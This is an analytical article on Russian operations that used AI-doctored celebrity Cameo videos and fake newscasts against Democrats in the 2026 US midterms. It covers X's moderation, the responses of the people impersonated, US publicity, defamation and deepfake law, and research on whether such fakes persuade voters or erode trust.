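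In a July 2 letter, House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) complained that ODNI had given the committee a single staff-level briefing on threats to the 2026 elections, and asked for monthly briefings. On October 15, intelligence officials tried to brief election officials over a secure connection but could not get the connection to work. According to InternetUA, the briefing would have been the first of its kind in more than two years, and an American official hoped to hold it the following week.

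The cuts may not fully explain why officials said nothing about the celebrity videos. The 2024 statements concerned fakes about the voting process, which officials have a particular duty to correct. The celebrity videos attacked a party instead and seem to have reached few people, and an official warning might have led more people to watch them.

A fuller account may come much later. The intelligence agencies did not release a declassified version of their assessment of foreign threats to the 2022 midterms until December 2023, 13 months after that election. Matishak cites that assessment as a precedent for Russia's use of Ukraine as a wedge issue.

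## How did the platforms, the celebrities and the news organisations respond?

X suspended some of the accounts that posted Matryoshka's videos about Democrats, but at least two posts with celebrity clips stayed online for more than six days. Publicists for Jamie Lee Curtis and Eric Braeden said the videos of their clients were fake. News organisations responded mainly by reporting on the campaign. The actors have little recourse under American law, because the people behind the posts are anonymous and probably live abroad.

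### The posts that stayed online

Two posts from September 18 show most clearly how X handled the celebrity clips. One contains the clips of Alyssa Milano, Rachael Harris and Sean Astin. Lead Stories' *FAKE New York Times Videos Of Leonardo DiCaprio, Eric Braeden, Other Celebs* (2026) examines the other, which contains clips of Braeden, a star of the soap opera *The Young and the Restless*, and the actors Annie Potts and Patrick Fabian. The makers of these three clips took Cameo recordings and added false speech, captions, footage of politicians and the New York Times logo.

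In the Braeden clip, a voice like his says, "I'm joining Leonardo DiCaprio's All Democrats Are Criminals campaign." The clip also shows footage of DiCaprio from a July 2019 MTV interview, with a CNN logo on screen. The logo suggests that the footage came from an earlier fake, possibly one of the first sixteen clips, which all had the CNN logo.

The two posts went up on X about eleven minutes apart, judging by their identification numbers, which encode the time of posting. Their captions are similar and share a hashtag, so anyone at X who found one could easily have found the other. Both were still online when Lead Stories archived them on September 24.

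Since 2020, when it was still called Twitter, X has had a rule against sharing substantially altered media in a misleading way if the result is likely to cause harm or confuse the public. X can label a post, limit its reach or remove it. A forged endorsement under a newspaper's logo, weeks before an election, seems to meet all of the rule's conditions.

X also bans impersonation, but that rule mainly covers accounts that pretend to belong to someone else, and the September 18 posters pretended only to be ordinary users sharing news about celebrities. The rule against networks of fake accounts fits these posts better, but X has to recognise the network to apply it, whereas a moderator can identify an altered video by comparing it with the original.

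### What X removed

X did act against other Russian posts about the midterms, including some from the same network.

| Posts | When they appeared | What happened on X |
|---|---|---|
| Videos about Democrats that Graphika found | September 10–14 | X suspended the accounts |
| Two posts with forged New York Times clips of actors | September 18 | Both were still online on September 24 |
| Storm-1516's videos about James Talarico | October 20 | X suspended the first account by late October 21, but copies remained |

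X's suspensions in the first row probably affected some celebrity clips, since Graphika's material included the fakes of Sarah Jessica Parker and Julia Roberts. But other accounts posted the next wave a few days later, and suspending some accounts does little harm to a network that treats them as disposable.

X acted faster on the Talarico videos. NPR reported that by late on October 21, the day after the videos appeared, X had suspended the account that first posted them and one of the three large accounts that had spread the accusation. The other two had deleted their posts. X's warning about a possible proxy applied to the original account, not to the video, so a viewer could have read it and still believed the accusation.

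MPR News reported that X had also taken down the first posts of a similar fake about Sherrod Brown and suspended the users for breaking its rules. The article did not specify which rules and quoted no statement from the company.

Even this fairly quick response came after one of the Talarico videos had gained hundreds of thousands of views, and copies of the Talarico and Brown videos were still online on October 27. When X removes a post, simple reposts of it disappear too, but X has to find each copy that somebody has downloaded and uploaded again. Software can search for matching videos, although cropping or re-editing a video can make a match harder to detect.

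X may have acted faster in October because the Talarico videos accused a named candidate of a crime, reached many more people and appeared two weeks before the election. Press coverage may also have helped. The comparison rests on only a few posts, so it doesn't show that X always took Storm-1516 more seriously than Matryoshka. The record would also be missing any other celebrity clips that X removed before a fact-checker saw them.

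### Moderation on X and Bluesky

In 2025, CheckFirst and Reset Tech reported that Bluesky had suspended 65% of the fake accounts they had identified there as part of the Matryoshka network, while X had taken minimal action despite repeated reports about the operation.

Bluesky also forbids impersonation and requires parody accounts to identify themselves as parodies in both their name and their profile description. The 2025 figure suggests that Bluesky enforced its rules against this network more consistently than X did. But the figure predates the celebrity clips by more than a year, and Bluesky is much smaller, which may make a network easier to find.

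According to Oremus and Jiménez, the network's false video about USAID spread widely when X's owner, Elon Musk, reposted it. The video was the network's one clear success of early 2025. Musk may well have believed it was real, but moderators have difficulty containing a fake that the head of the company has shared with his followers.

Celebrity deepfakes with no known link to Russia were also spreading on X after the midterms. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots*, described altered photographs of Billie Eilish, Kendall Jenner and others, and wrote that platforms like X "engage in little moderation". On November 2, one account posted pictures of Miley Cyrus looking unhealthily thin, and a week later it posted pictures in which she seemed several sizes larger. Somebody had made the second set by putting her face on a photograph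 of the actress Lena Dunham.

The posters apparently wanted money. Many had verified accounts, which can earn money from X when their posts become popular. Matryoshka's operators had a political purpose, and no published report shows that X paid them. But both groups altered real pictures of famous people, and paying for popular posts gives users a reason to share such fakes without checking them.

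### Statements by the people impersonated

The most direct response came from Braeden's publicist, Charles Sherman, who told Lead Stories in a September 24 email that the claim about Braeden's support for the campaign was "Totally false." The original Cameo video supports the denial, because Braeden appears in the same footage and does not mention the campaign. The denial alone would not be proof, since an actor who regretted a political statement might also deny it.

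Jamie Lee Curtis's publicist also denied that the video of Curtis was genuine, according to Torres's article of September 23. Neither publicist seems to have discussed Russia, which is understandable, since they could confirm that their clients had not said these things but had no special knowledge of who had made the clips.

The Insider quotes none of the nine actors it named, but that does not show that they stayed silent. The outlet published its first article while the clips were still appearing, and it may not have asked the actors for comment. An actor may also have complained to X privately.

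Celebrities have good reasons not to make a public statement. Few people seem to have seen the clips, and a denial from Julia Roberts would have reached far more, many of whom would have been hearing of the accusation for the first time. But a short denial gives fact-checkers something to quote, which is particularly useful when nobody has found the original footage.

The network also invented a response from the actors in its forged CNN clip about a lawsuit over their likenesses. Anyone looking for the celebrities' reactions could easily mistake the clip for news. It is not evidence that any of them took legal action, though it does not rule that out.

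### Statements about the Storm-1516 videos

The people whom Storm-1516 targeted or impersonated in October responded more fully. Haya Akbik, a former intern for Sherrod Brown, found her name and picture in a fake newscast about him. She told the Associated Press that the claims attributed to her were "completely made up", according to MPR News, and called on Congress to regulate "AI slop on the internet".

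"It's my name, it's my reputation," Akbik said. In one respect, Akbik was worse off than the actors. Most people already know what Julia Roberts looks like and can find plenty of information about her, but a stranger who searches for a former intern's name may find little besides the false accusation.

Talarico's spokesperson, JT Ennis, said that powerful people were slandering the candidate with "AI deepfakes, foreign bots, and conspiracy theories" because they could not beat him with the truth. Ennis was responding to the sexual assault accusation, not to the celebrity clips that reportedly named Talarico.

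The campaign had responded similarly before. In June, *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) reported on AI-generated advertisements by Citizens for Sanity, an American conservative group. In one, a lifelike Talarico wears a dress and sings about transgender children. Ennis blamed Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, and "special interests in DC" for distorting the candidate's likeness. Both statements present the fakes as attacks by a corrupt political system. This works as a campaign message, but it blurs the difference between a foreign operation and an American group that publishes under its own name.

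### CNN, the New York Times and MS NOW

MS NOW broke the story and seems to have been the first to tell a large American audience that the clips were fake. Greenfield mocked its report in a column and doubted that Russia was responsible, but he too accepted that the clips did not come from CNN, describing the CNN logos as "unauthorized". After the MS NOW report, the operators circulated fake clips in which its author, Brandy Zadrozny, seemed to retract it.

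The New York Times published its article about the videos on September 18, the same day that the six forged Times clips appeared on X. Anyone who checked the clips on the newspaper's website could have found reporting on the campaign behind them. That is probably more useful than a brief denial, although it only helps people who leave X to look.

CNN could confirm whether a particular report was real, as it had in 2024 with the doctored recording of David Chalian, though it could do little to show who made the clips. Such confirmation matters more for a plausible forgery, like the report about a lawsuit, than for a clip in which an actor calls a whole party criminal.

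The Insider withheld links to the fake videos, while Lead Stories linked to the posts on X, named the accounts and saved archived copies. The archived copies let readers check the evidence even if X later deletes the posts, and the links gave X the exact addresses of two posts to remove. The links probably did little harm, since someone who follows a link from a fact-check already knows that the video is fake.

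### Cameo

In the earlier case of the doctored videos about Volodymyr Zelensky, a Cameo spokesperson said the company typically removes the content and suspends the purchaser's account after substantiating a violation. The statement appears in *U.S. celebrities were tricked into recording videos later doctored into anti-Zelenskyy propaganda*, NBC News Clone's copy of an NBC News article.

Suspending purchasers does little against voice cloning. The operators could copy recordings from the actors' public Cameo pages without buying one, and the person who ordered the original greeting was probably a fan who had done nothing wrong.

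The originals contain nothing false, and removing them could even make matters worse, because Lead Stories used them to show that the clips were forgeries. Cameo could make copying harder by putting a large watermark across its public videos or requiring users to log in to watch them. A determined forger could still crop the picture or use an interview instead, as the makers of the Braeden clip did with DiCaprio.

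### Can an actor sue over a cloned voice?

Many American states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control certain uses of their name, image and often their voice. Courts and legislatures developed it mainly to stop companies from using celebrities in advertising without permission. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue over a car commercial in which another singer imitated her voice.

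Many actors work in California, but the state's main publicity statute would be hard to use against the September clips. It covers merchandise and advertising, and the people behind the clips were not selling anything. It also makes an exception for political campaigns, which protects ordinary political speech such as a leaflet with an opponent's photograph on it. A court might refuse to extend the exception to a forgery, but an actor could not count on that.

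Defamation is another possible claim. A public figure must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. That is usually difficult, but not when the defendant invented the words. The actor would still have to show that the fake endorsement harmed their reputation. A private person such as Akbik often needs to prove only that the speaker was careless about the truth.

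The NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress, is meant to fill some of these gaps. The version introduced in April 2025 would give everyone a federal right over realistic digital copies of their voice and likeness, even if no one uses the copies to sell anything. SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, endorsed the bill. The bill includes exceptions for news, commentary and parody, but a cloned voice that deceives viewers about how an actor votes would be hard to defend as any of these.

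The takedown procedure would be the most useful part for an actor. The actor could notify a platform of an unauthorised copy, and the platform would have to remove it promptly to avoid liability. The 2025 text would also let the actor seek a subpoena to identify the uploader. The Take It Down Act of 2025 already requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request, but it does not cover political fakes.

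### Why is it hard to sue the platform?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally prevents an actor who cannot find whoever posted a video from suing X instead. Courts may not treat a platform as the publisher of something a user posted, so X is not liable for a defamatory video in the way a newspaper might be. The law also protects platforms that remove posts in good faith.

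There is an exception for intellectual property, but courts disagree on whether it covers the right of publicity. A federal appeals court in California has limited the exception to federal intellectual property law, which excludes publicity rights because they come from state law. Another in Philadelphia took the opposite view in 2021, when it let the television presenter Karen Hepp sue Facebook over an advertisement that used her photograph without permission. An actor's chances against X could therefore depend on where the case is heard.

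### What do election-deepfake laws cover?

More than two dozen states have laws on deepfakes in elections. Texas bans political deepfakes in the 30 days before an election, and violations are a Class A misdemeanor, as Tuquero reported. For the midterms, that period began on October 4. The first celebrity clips appeared 53 days before the vote, and the clips of Milano, Harris and Astin appeared 46 days before it, so they were too early for the ban. The October 20 videos about Talarico appeared two weeks before Election Day, within the 30-day period.

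The time limit also left American campaigners free to use the technology earlier in the year. In March, the National Republican Senatorial Committee published an advertisement in which an artificial Talarico reads the real Talarico's posts. In June, Citizens for Sanity published six AI-generated advertisements about him, which received roughly 1.4 million impressions on Facebook. Zelly Martin, a communication researcher at the University of Tampa, told Tuquero that by the time the ban applies, "a lot of the damage is already going to have been done".

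A longer ban would restrict more political speech, including satire, and courts have been sceptical of such restrictions. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that would have required large platforms to remove or label some election deepfakes, because it conflicted with Section 230. X was one of the companies that challenged the law. The same judge struck down a related California law, aimed at people who distribute the fakes, because it violated the right to free speech.

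### Anonymous posters abroad

All these remedies are much weaker when the poster is anonymous and lives in another country. An actor can sue an unknown person and ask the court to order X to hand over account records, which might include an email address and the IP addresses used to access the account. If the poster used a proxy and a throwaway email address, those records may not identify them.

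Even learning who made the video might not help the actor. An American court can order a person in Russia to pay damages, but a Russian court is unlikely to help the actor collect the money. Prosecutors using Texas law would also struggle to bring that person to trial, because the United States has no extradition treaty with Russia. American prosecutors charged Yevgeny Prigozhin in 2018 over the Internet Research Agency's work, but he died in Russia five years later without standing trial.

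A copyright complaint might have been more practical. Section 230 does not protect platforms from federal copyright claims, and American law gives them a strong reason to remove a copied video promptly when the copyright owner complains. The owner of a Cameo recording, or of MTV's interview with DiCaprio, could complain without knowing who posted the copy. To dispute the removal, the poster would have to provide a name and address and accept the authority of an American court, which a covert operator would be very unlikely to do. But the operator could upload the same clip from another account, and the owner would have to complain again.

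## What were the videos meant to achieve, and did they work?

The celebrity clips almost certainly changed too few votes to decide any race. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, and the three Senate candidates the clips reportedly named all won. The operators' aims are harder to establish, because nobody has found their instructions and most experts who discussed Russia's motives were talking about its operations in general.

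### The proposed aims

Darren Linvill thinks Russia's main purpose is to weaken American support for Ukraine, and told NPR that "the main issue for Russia is and has to be Ukraine". Congress votes on aid and sanctions, so Russia has an interest in who sits there. Some of the celebrity clips include complaints about "the Zelensky regime", but most of the accusations have nothing to do with the war. If weakening support for Ukraine was the purpose, Russia pursued it mainly by attacking Democrats, who are more likely than Republicans to vote for aid.

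Representative Jim Himes described the aim as "a sense of chaos and anarchy". That explanation is hard to test because almost any divisive video would fit it. Chaos alone also does not explain why the clips attacked only Democrats.

Gordon (2026), in *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections*, proposed a related aim, creating mistrust of Western electoral processes. The celebrity clips don't fit this aim well because they attack a party, not the way officials count votes. Other fakes may have served that purpose. The researchers NPR interviewed expected Russian operations to shift their focus to voting and ballot processing around Election Day.

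Lisa Kaplan, the founder of Alethea, thinks the operators care more about turnout than about changing opinions. Videos that anger Republicans may get more of them to the polls, and videos that disgust Democrats may keep some at home. The accusations about children seem well suited to provoking both reactions. But Kaplan was describing the final posts before the election, and the first celebrity clips appeared more than seven weeks before it. That is a long time for anger at a short video to last. Her explanation fits the October videos about James Talarico better.

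These aims are compatible. Lower Democratic turnout could produce a Congress less willing to help Ukraine, and a bitter campaign would benefit Russia whoever won.

### Did the operators want press coverage?

The clips may also have been meant for journalists, or for whoever pays the network. Matryoshka's operators regularly send their own fakes to newsrooms and fact-checkers, which makes little sense if they only want to reach voters.

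Evidence from another operation makes the second possibility plausible. In 2024 the political scientist Thomas Rid wrote in *Foreign Affairs* about leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, the Moscow company behind Doppelgänger. He argued that the company exaggerated its influence to its Russian sponsors and used Western coverage of its work as proof of success. A contractor whose sponsors accept such proof would welcome an article in the New York Times, even one that called the videos fake.

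The inflated view counts fit this explanation too, because fake views look impressive in a progress report even though they don't represent potential voters. They could also have had a more ordinary purpose, since real users may take a clip more seriously if 200,000 people seem to have watched it.

The operators may have forged a retraction by Brandy Zadrozny to provoke a second round of stories as well as to discredit her. They did get more coverage, including an article by Shalev that mentioned the fake Zadrozny clips in its subheading. The operators probably at least welcomed the publicity, but nobody has published the contracts and messages that would show whether it was their main purpose.

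### The election result

Associated Press' *The Latest* (2026) described the midterm results as a widespread repudiation of President Trump and the Republican Party. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) reported that in the early hours of November 4, while votes were still being counted, Democrats had 220 seats in the House and 53 in the Senate, including two independents.

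Roy Cooper won in North Carolina, Jon Ossoff in Georgia and Talarico in Texas, where no Democrat had won a Senate election since 1988. Three other candidates on Torres's list of the network's nine targets won: Sherrod Brown in Ohio, Troy Jackson in Maine and Joshua Turek in Iowa.

The videos did not prevent a Democratic victory, if that was the goal, but the result does not show that they had no effect. Showing that would require a comparison with the same election without the videos. A candidate who won by five points might have won by slightly more without them.

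Democrats also did better in the election than in the polls, according to Open Measures' *After the Vote*. This doesn't settle whether the clips worked either, because some people polled in October could already have seen them, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. News of a Russian campaign against the party may even have helped Democrats slightly by making some of their supporters more determined to vote.

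Nobody could pick out the effect of a few obscure posts on X from the vote totals, because other influences were much larger. PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) attributed the party's Senate victory to voters' frustration with Trump. In Texas alone, advertisers spent nearly $590 million on the Senate primary and general election.

### Could the clips have changed enough votes to matter?

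A rough calculation shows better than the election result whether the videos worked. If 100,000 American voters had watched a celebrity clip, and one in 100 had abandoned a Democratic candidate because of it, Democrats would have lost 1,000 votes. Both assumptions are generous. A popular post seems to have reached only a few thousand real people.

That makes 1,000 votes in the whole country. Texas has about 9% of the population, so its share would be about 90 votes, and more than eight million people voted there in the 2022 midterms. If the 1,000 votes were spread evenly over the 435 House districts, the clips would have changed two or three in each. Even if all of those voters switched to the Republican, the margin would move by about five votes. Iowa had one of the closest House elections of recent decades in 2020, and the winner was ahead by six votes.

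The viewers would not have been spread evenly, and a clip naming Ossoff might have interested more people in Georgia than elsewhere. But deciding a Senate race would take an effect many times larger than these assumptions allow.

A typical survey could hardly measure the videos' effect. If 100,000 American adults saw them, that is about one in 2,700, so a poll of 1,500 people would probably include one viewer or none. X could identify the accounts that loaded the posts, and researchers could then survey their owners, but X has not announced any such study.

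### What post-election analyses say

Analyses published since the vote broadly agree that foreign fakes did not decide it. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026), published on November 12, draws this conclusion about the midterms as a whole in its headline, and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim than "did not seem to". The experts the Singaporean broadcaster interviewed thought the real harm might be deeper divisions and lower trust.

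In September 2026, *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) described a classified review of the 2024 presidential election. According to Matishak's sources, the review found no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered, though Russia, China and Iran had all run influence campaigns. Intelligence agencies can look for tampering with the vote much more easily than they can work out why people voted as they did. A similar review of the 2026 midterms might therefore provide little evidence about whether Russia's efforts worked, even if it described them in detail.

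### Does this kind of propaganda change minds?

The best study of an actual Russian operation on American voters is about the 2016 election. Gregory Eady and colleagues published it in *Nature Communications* in 2023. They surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users several times during the campaign and collected posts from the accounts those people followed. They then estimated how many posts by the Internet Research Agency and other foreign influence accounts had appeared in each person's feed, and checked whether people who could have seen more of them changed their views more.

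The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, which was highest among people who already identified strongly as Republicans. In the last month of the campaign, the average participant could have seen about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians.

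Lautman cites the same operation as a success because millions of real Americans shared its posts. Both accounts can be right, since people often share what they already believe. But the study covered only one platform and left out Russia's hacking of Democratic emails, which may have mattered more. A sample of that size could also miss a very small effect, and people weren't randomly assigned to see the posts.

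Linvill's view fits these results. "It is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever," he told NPR, but an operation can reinforce what people already believe. The celebrity clips may have pleased viewers who already thought Democrats were criminals, but few of those viewers would have voted for Democrats anyway.

Real celebrities can sometimes move votes. The economists Craig Garthwaite and Timothy Moore compared places where Oprah Winfrey's magazine and book club were more and less popular, and estimated that her endorsement gave Barack Obama about a million additional votes in the 2008 Democratic primaries. But Winfrey had a loyal audience of millions and was recommending one Democrat over another. A supposed statement by Rachael Harris, seen once on a stranger's account, had no such audience and urged people not to vote for Democrats at all.

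### Do deepfakes persuade better than other fakes?

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested whether deepfake videos are more convincing than other formats. They showed more than 5,700 Americans a mock news feed. Some participants saw an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren as a deepfake video, while others got it as a sound recording or text. More than 40% of those who saw the video believed it, but the other formats were about as convincing.

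This suggests that using AI did not make the celebrity clips especially deceptive. A forged headline about Julia Roberts might have worked just as well. It also shows that many people will believe a deepfake if the claim is plausible enough, although believing in a scandal doesn't mean they will change their vote.

Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky reported a more worrying result in *Communications Psychology* in 2026. In three experiments, each with between 175 and 275 participants, people watched a deepfake in which someone seemed to confess to wrongdoing. A warning that the video was fake reduced its influence but did not remove it, even among people who believed the warning. The experiments tested judgments about a person's guilt, not voting, but they suggest that the false accusation against Talarico could have affected some viewers who knew it was fake. The celebrity clips probably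 had less of this effect, because most of them accused a whole party that viewers already had opinions about.

### Do they lower trust?

Many experts worry less about people believing fakes than about people doubting everything. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported this concern two days before the first celebrity clips appeared.

An older experiment gives it some support. In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a deepfake in which Barack Obama seems to insult Donald Trump. Only about one in six of those who saw a deceptive version believed it, but about a third were unsure, and those who were unsure then reported less trust in news on social media. Some distrust of news on social media is sensible, but it becomes harmful when people stop believing accurate reports as well.

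Politicians can exploit such doubt by calling a true story fake, and researchers call the benefit they gain the "liar's dividend". Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the tactic in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2025. Politicians who falsely dismissed a written report of a scandal as misinformation gained support. The tactic mostly failed when there was a video, and it did not lower trust in the media generally. Video may lose that advantage as people get used to deepfakes, and X users had already dismissed the genuine Mel Gibson video as a fake.

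Election officials also worried about whether AI-generated content was accurate and whether it might undermine public trust in elections, according to survey data presented at a meeting of researchers just before the midterms. Bode and Groome (2026) summarised the meeting in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*. The data concern AI content in general, and they show what officials feared, not whether trust declined.

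Americans had many other reasons to distrust political videos. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times what they spent in the 2024 cycle, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). If voters did become more suspicious of political videos, advertisements they saw repeatedly are a likelier cause than the fake celebrity clips, which few of them saw.

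Doubts about the election itself also came largely from within the United States. Open Measures found that thousands of accounts spread rumours of fraud on Election Day, often based on real power cuts and machine errors. The rumours subsided after Trump told the New York Times he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. He later shared posts that cast doubt on voting machines. Those posts excited some activists but did not spread much further. Trump's statements are a much more plausible influence on these rumours than the fake celebrity videos.

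### How much coverage do such fakes deserve?

Greenfield thought the videos had almost no effect. He wrote of their few interactions, "Really gonna tilt some midterms there." He objected to the report mainly because he saw it as an attempt by Democrats to revive old accusations about Trump and Russia. But people who take Russian operations seriously have a similar objection. If nearly everyone who hears about a fake hears about it from the press, coverage gives the operators an audience they could not find themselves, and perhaps something to show their sponsors.

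Accurate coverage can also do harm. In a 2024 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Emma Hoes and colleagues tested common ways of fighting misinformation, including fact-checks, on about 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The methods made people less likely to believe false claims, but also less likely to believe true ones. Frequent warnings about fake videos might therefore add to the distrust that the operators are thought to want.

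Those who favour coverage argue that a fake is easiest to stop before it becomes popular, and that a reporter who waits for a million views will publish after most of the damage is done. Lautman warned that Americans pick up Russian disinformation and repeat it without knowing where it came from. As a recent example, she cited large pro-Trump accounts that had shared some of the network's fakes about Germany, often without realising they were Russian.

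Early exposure may also help platforms and governments prepare. After the 2024 election, PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* quoted a researcher named Schiff, who believed that attention from the public, researchers and officials "did matter" in limiting harm from AI. For example, Meta had required advertisers to disclose AI in political advertisements, and TikTok had automatically labelled some AI-generated content. Schiff's view is reasonable but hard to prove, because the harm might have been small even without that attention.

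Much of the dispute is about whether anyone can predict which fake will succeed. Most of Matryoshka's posts reach few people, but its video about USAID reached millions after well-known accounts shared it. An operation that can make fakes cheaply can accept hundreds of failures for one success like that.

Fakes can also reach people through chatbots. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from Storm-1516's video about Talarico, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rumour may trust the answer more than a stranger's post. The audience was probably limited, since Bode and Groome cite a Pew Research Center finding that only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Detailed fact-checks can be especially useful here because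 they give these tools accurate information to find.

Journalists can report on an influence operation while limiting how much of its content they spread. Before an earlier midterm election, Graphika found an operation linked to the Internet Research Agency that had gained "minimal traction online". The company published its findings but only limited samples of the content. Similarly, The Insider withheld its links to the celebrity clips.

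On balance, the celebrity clips deserved coverage, but not much alarm. Specialist reports and fact-checks gave anyone who saw a clip a way to check it, and gave X a reason to act. Stories for a general audience were easier to justify when they explained that the views were fake and few people had watched. A headline about Russia deploying Hollywood stars against Democrats that didn't mention the tiny audience probably helped the network more than it helped readers.
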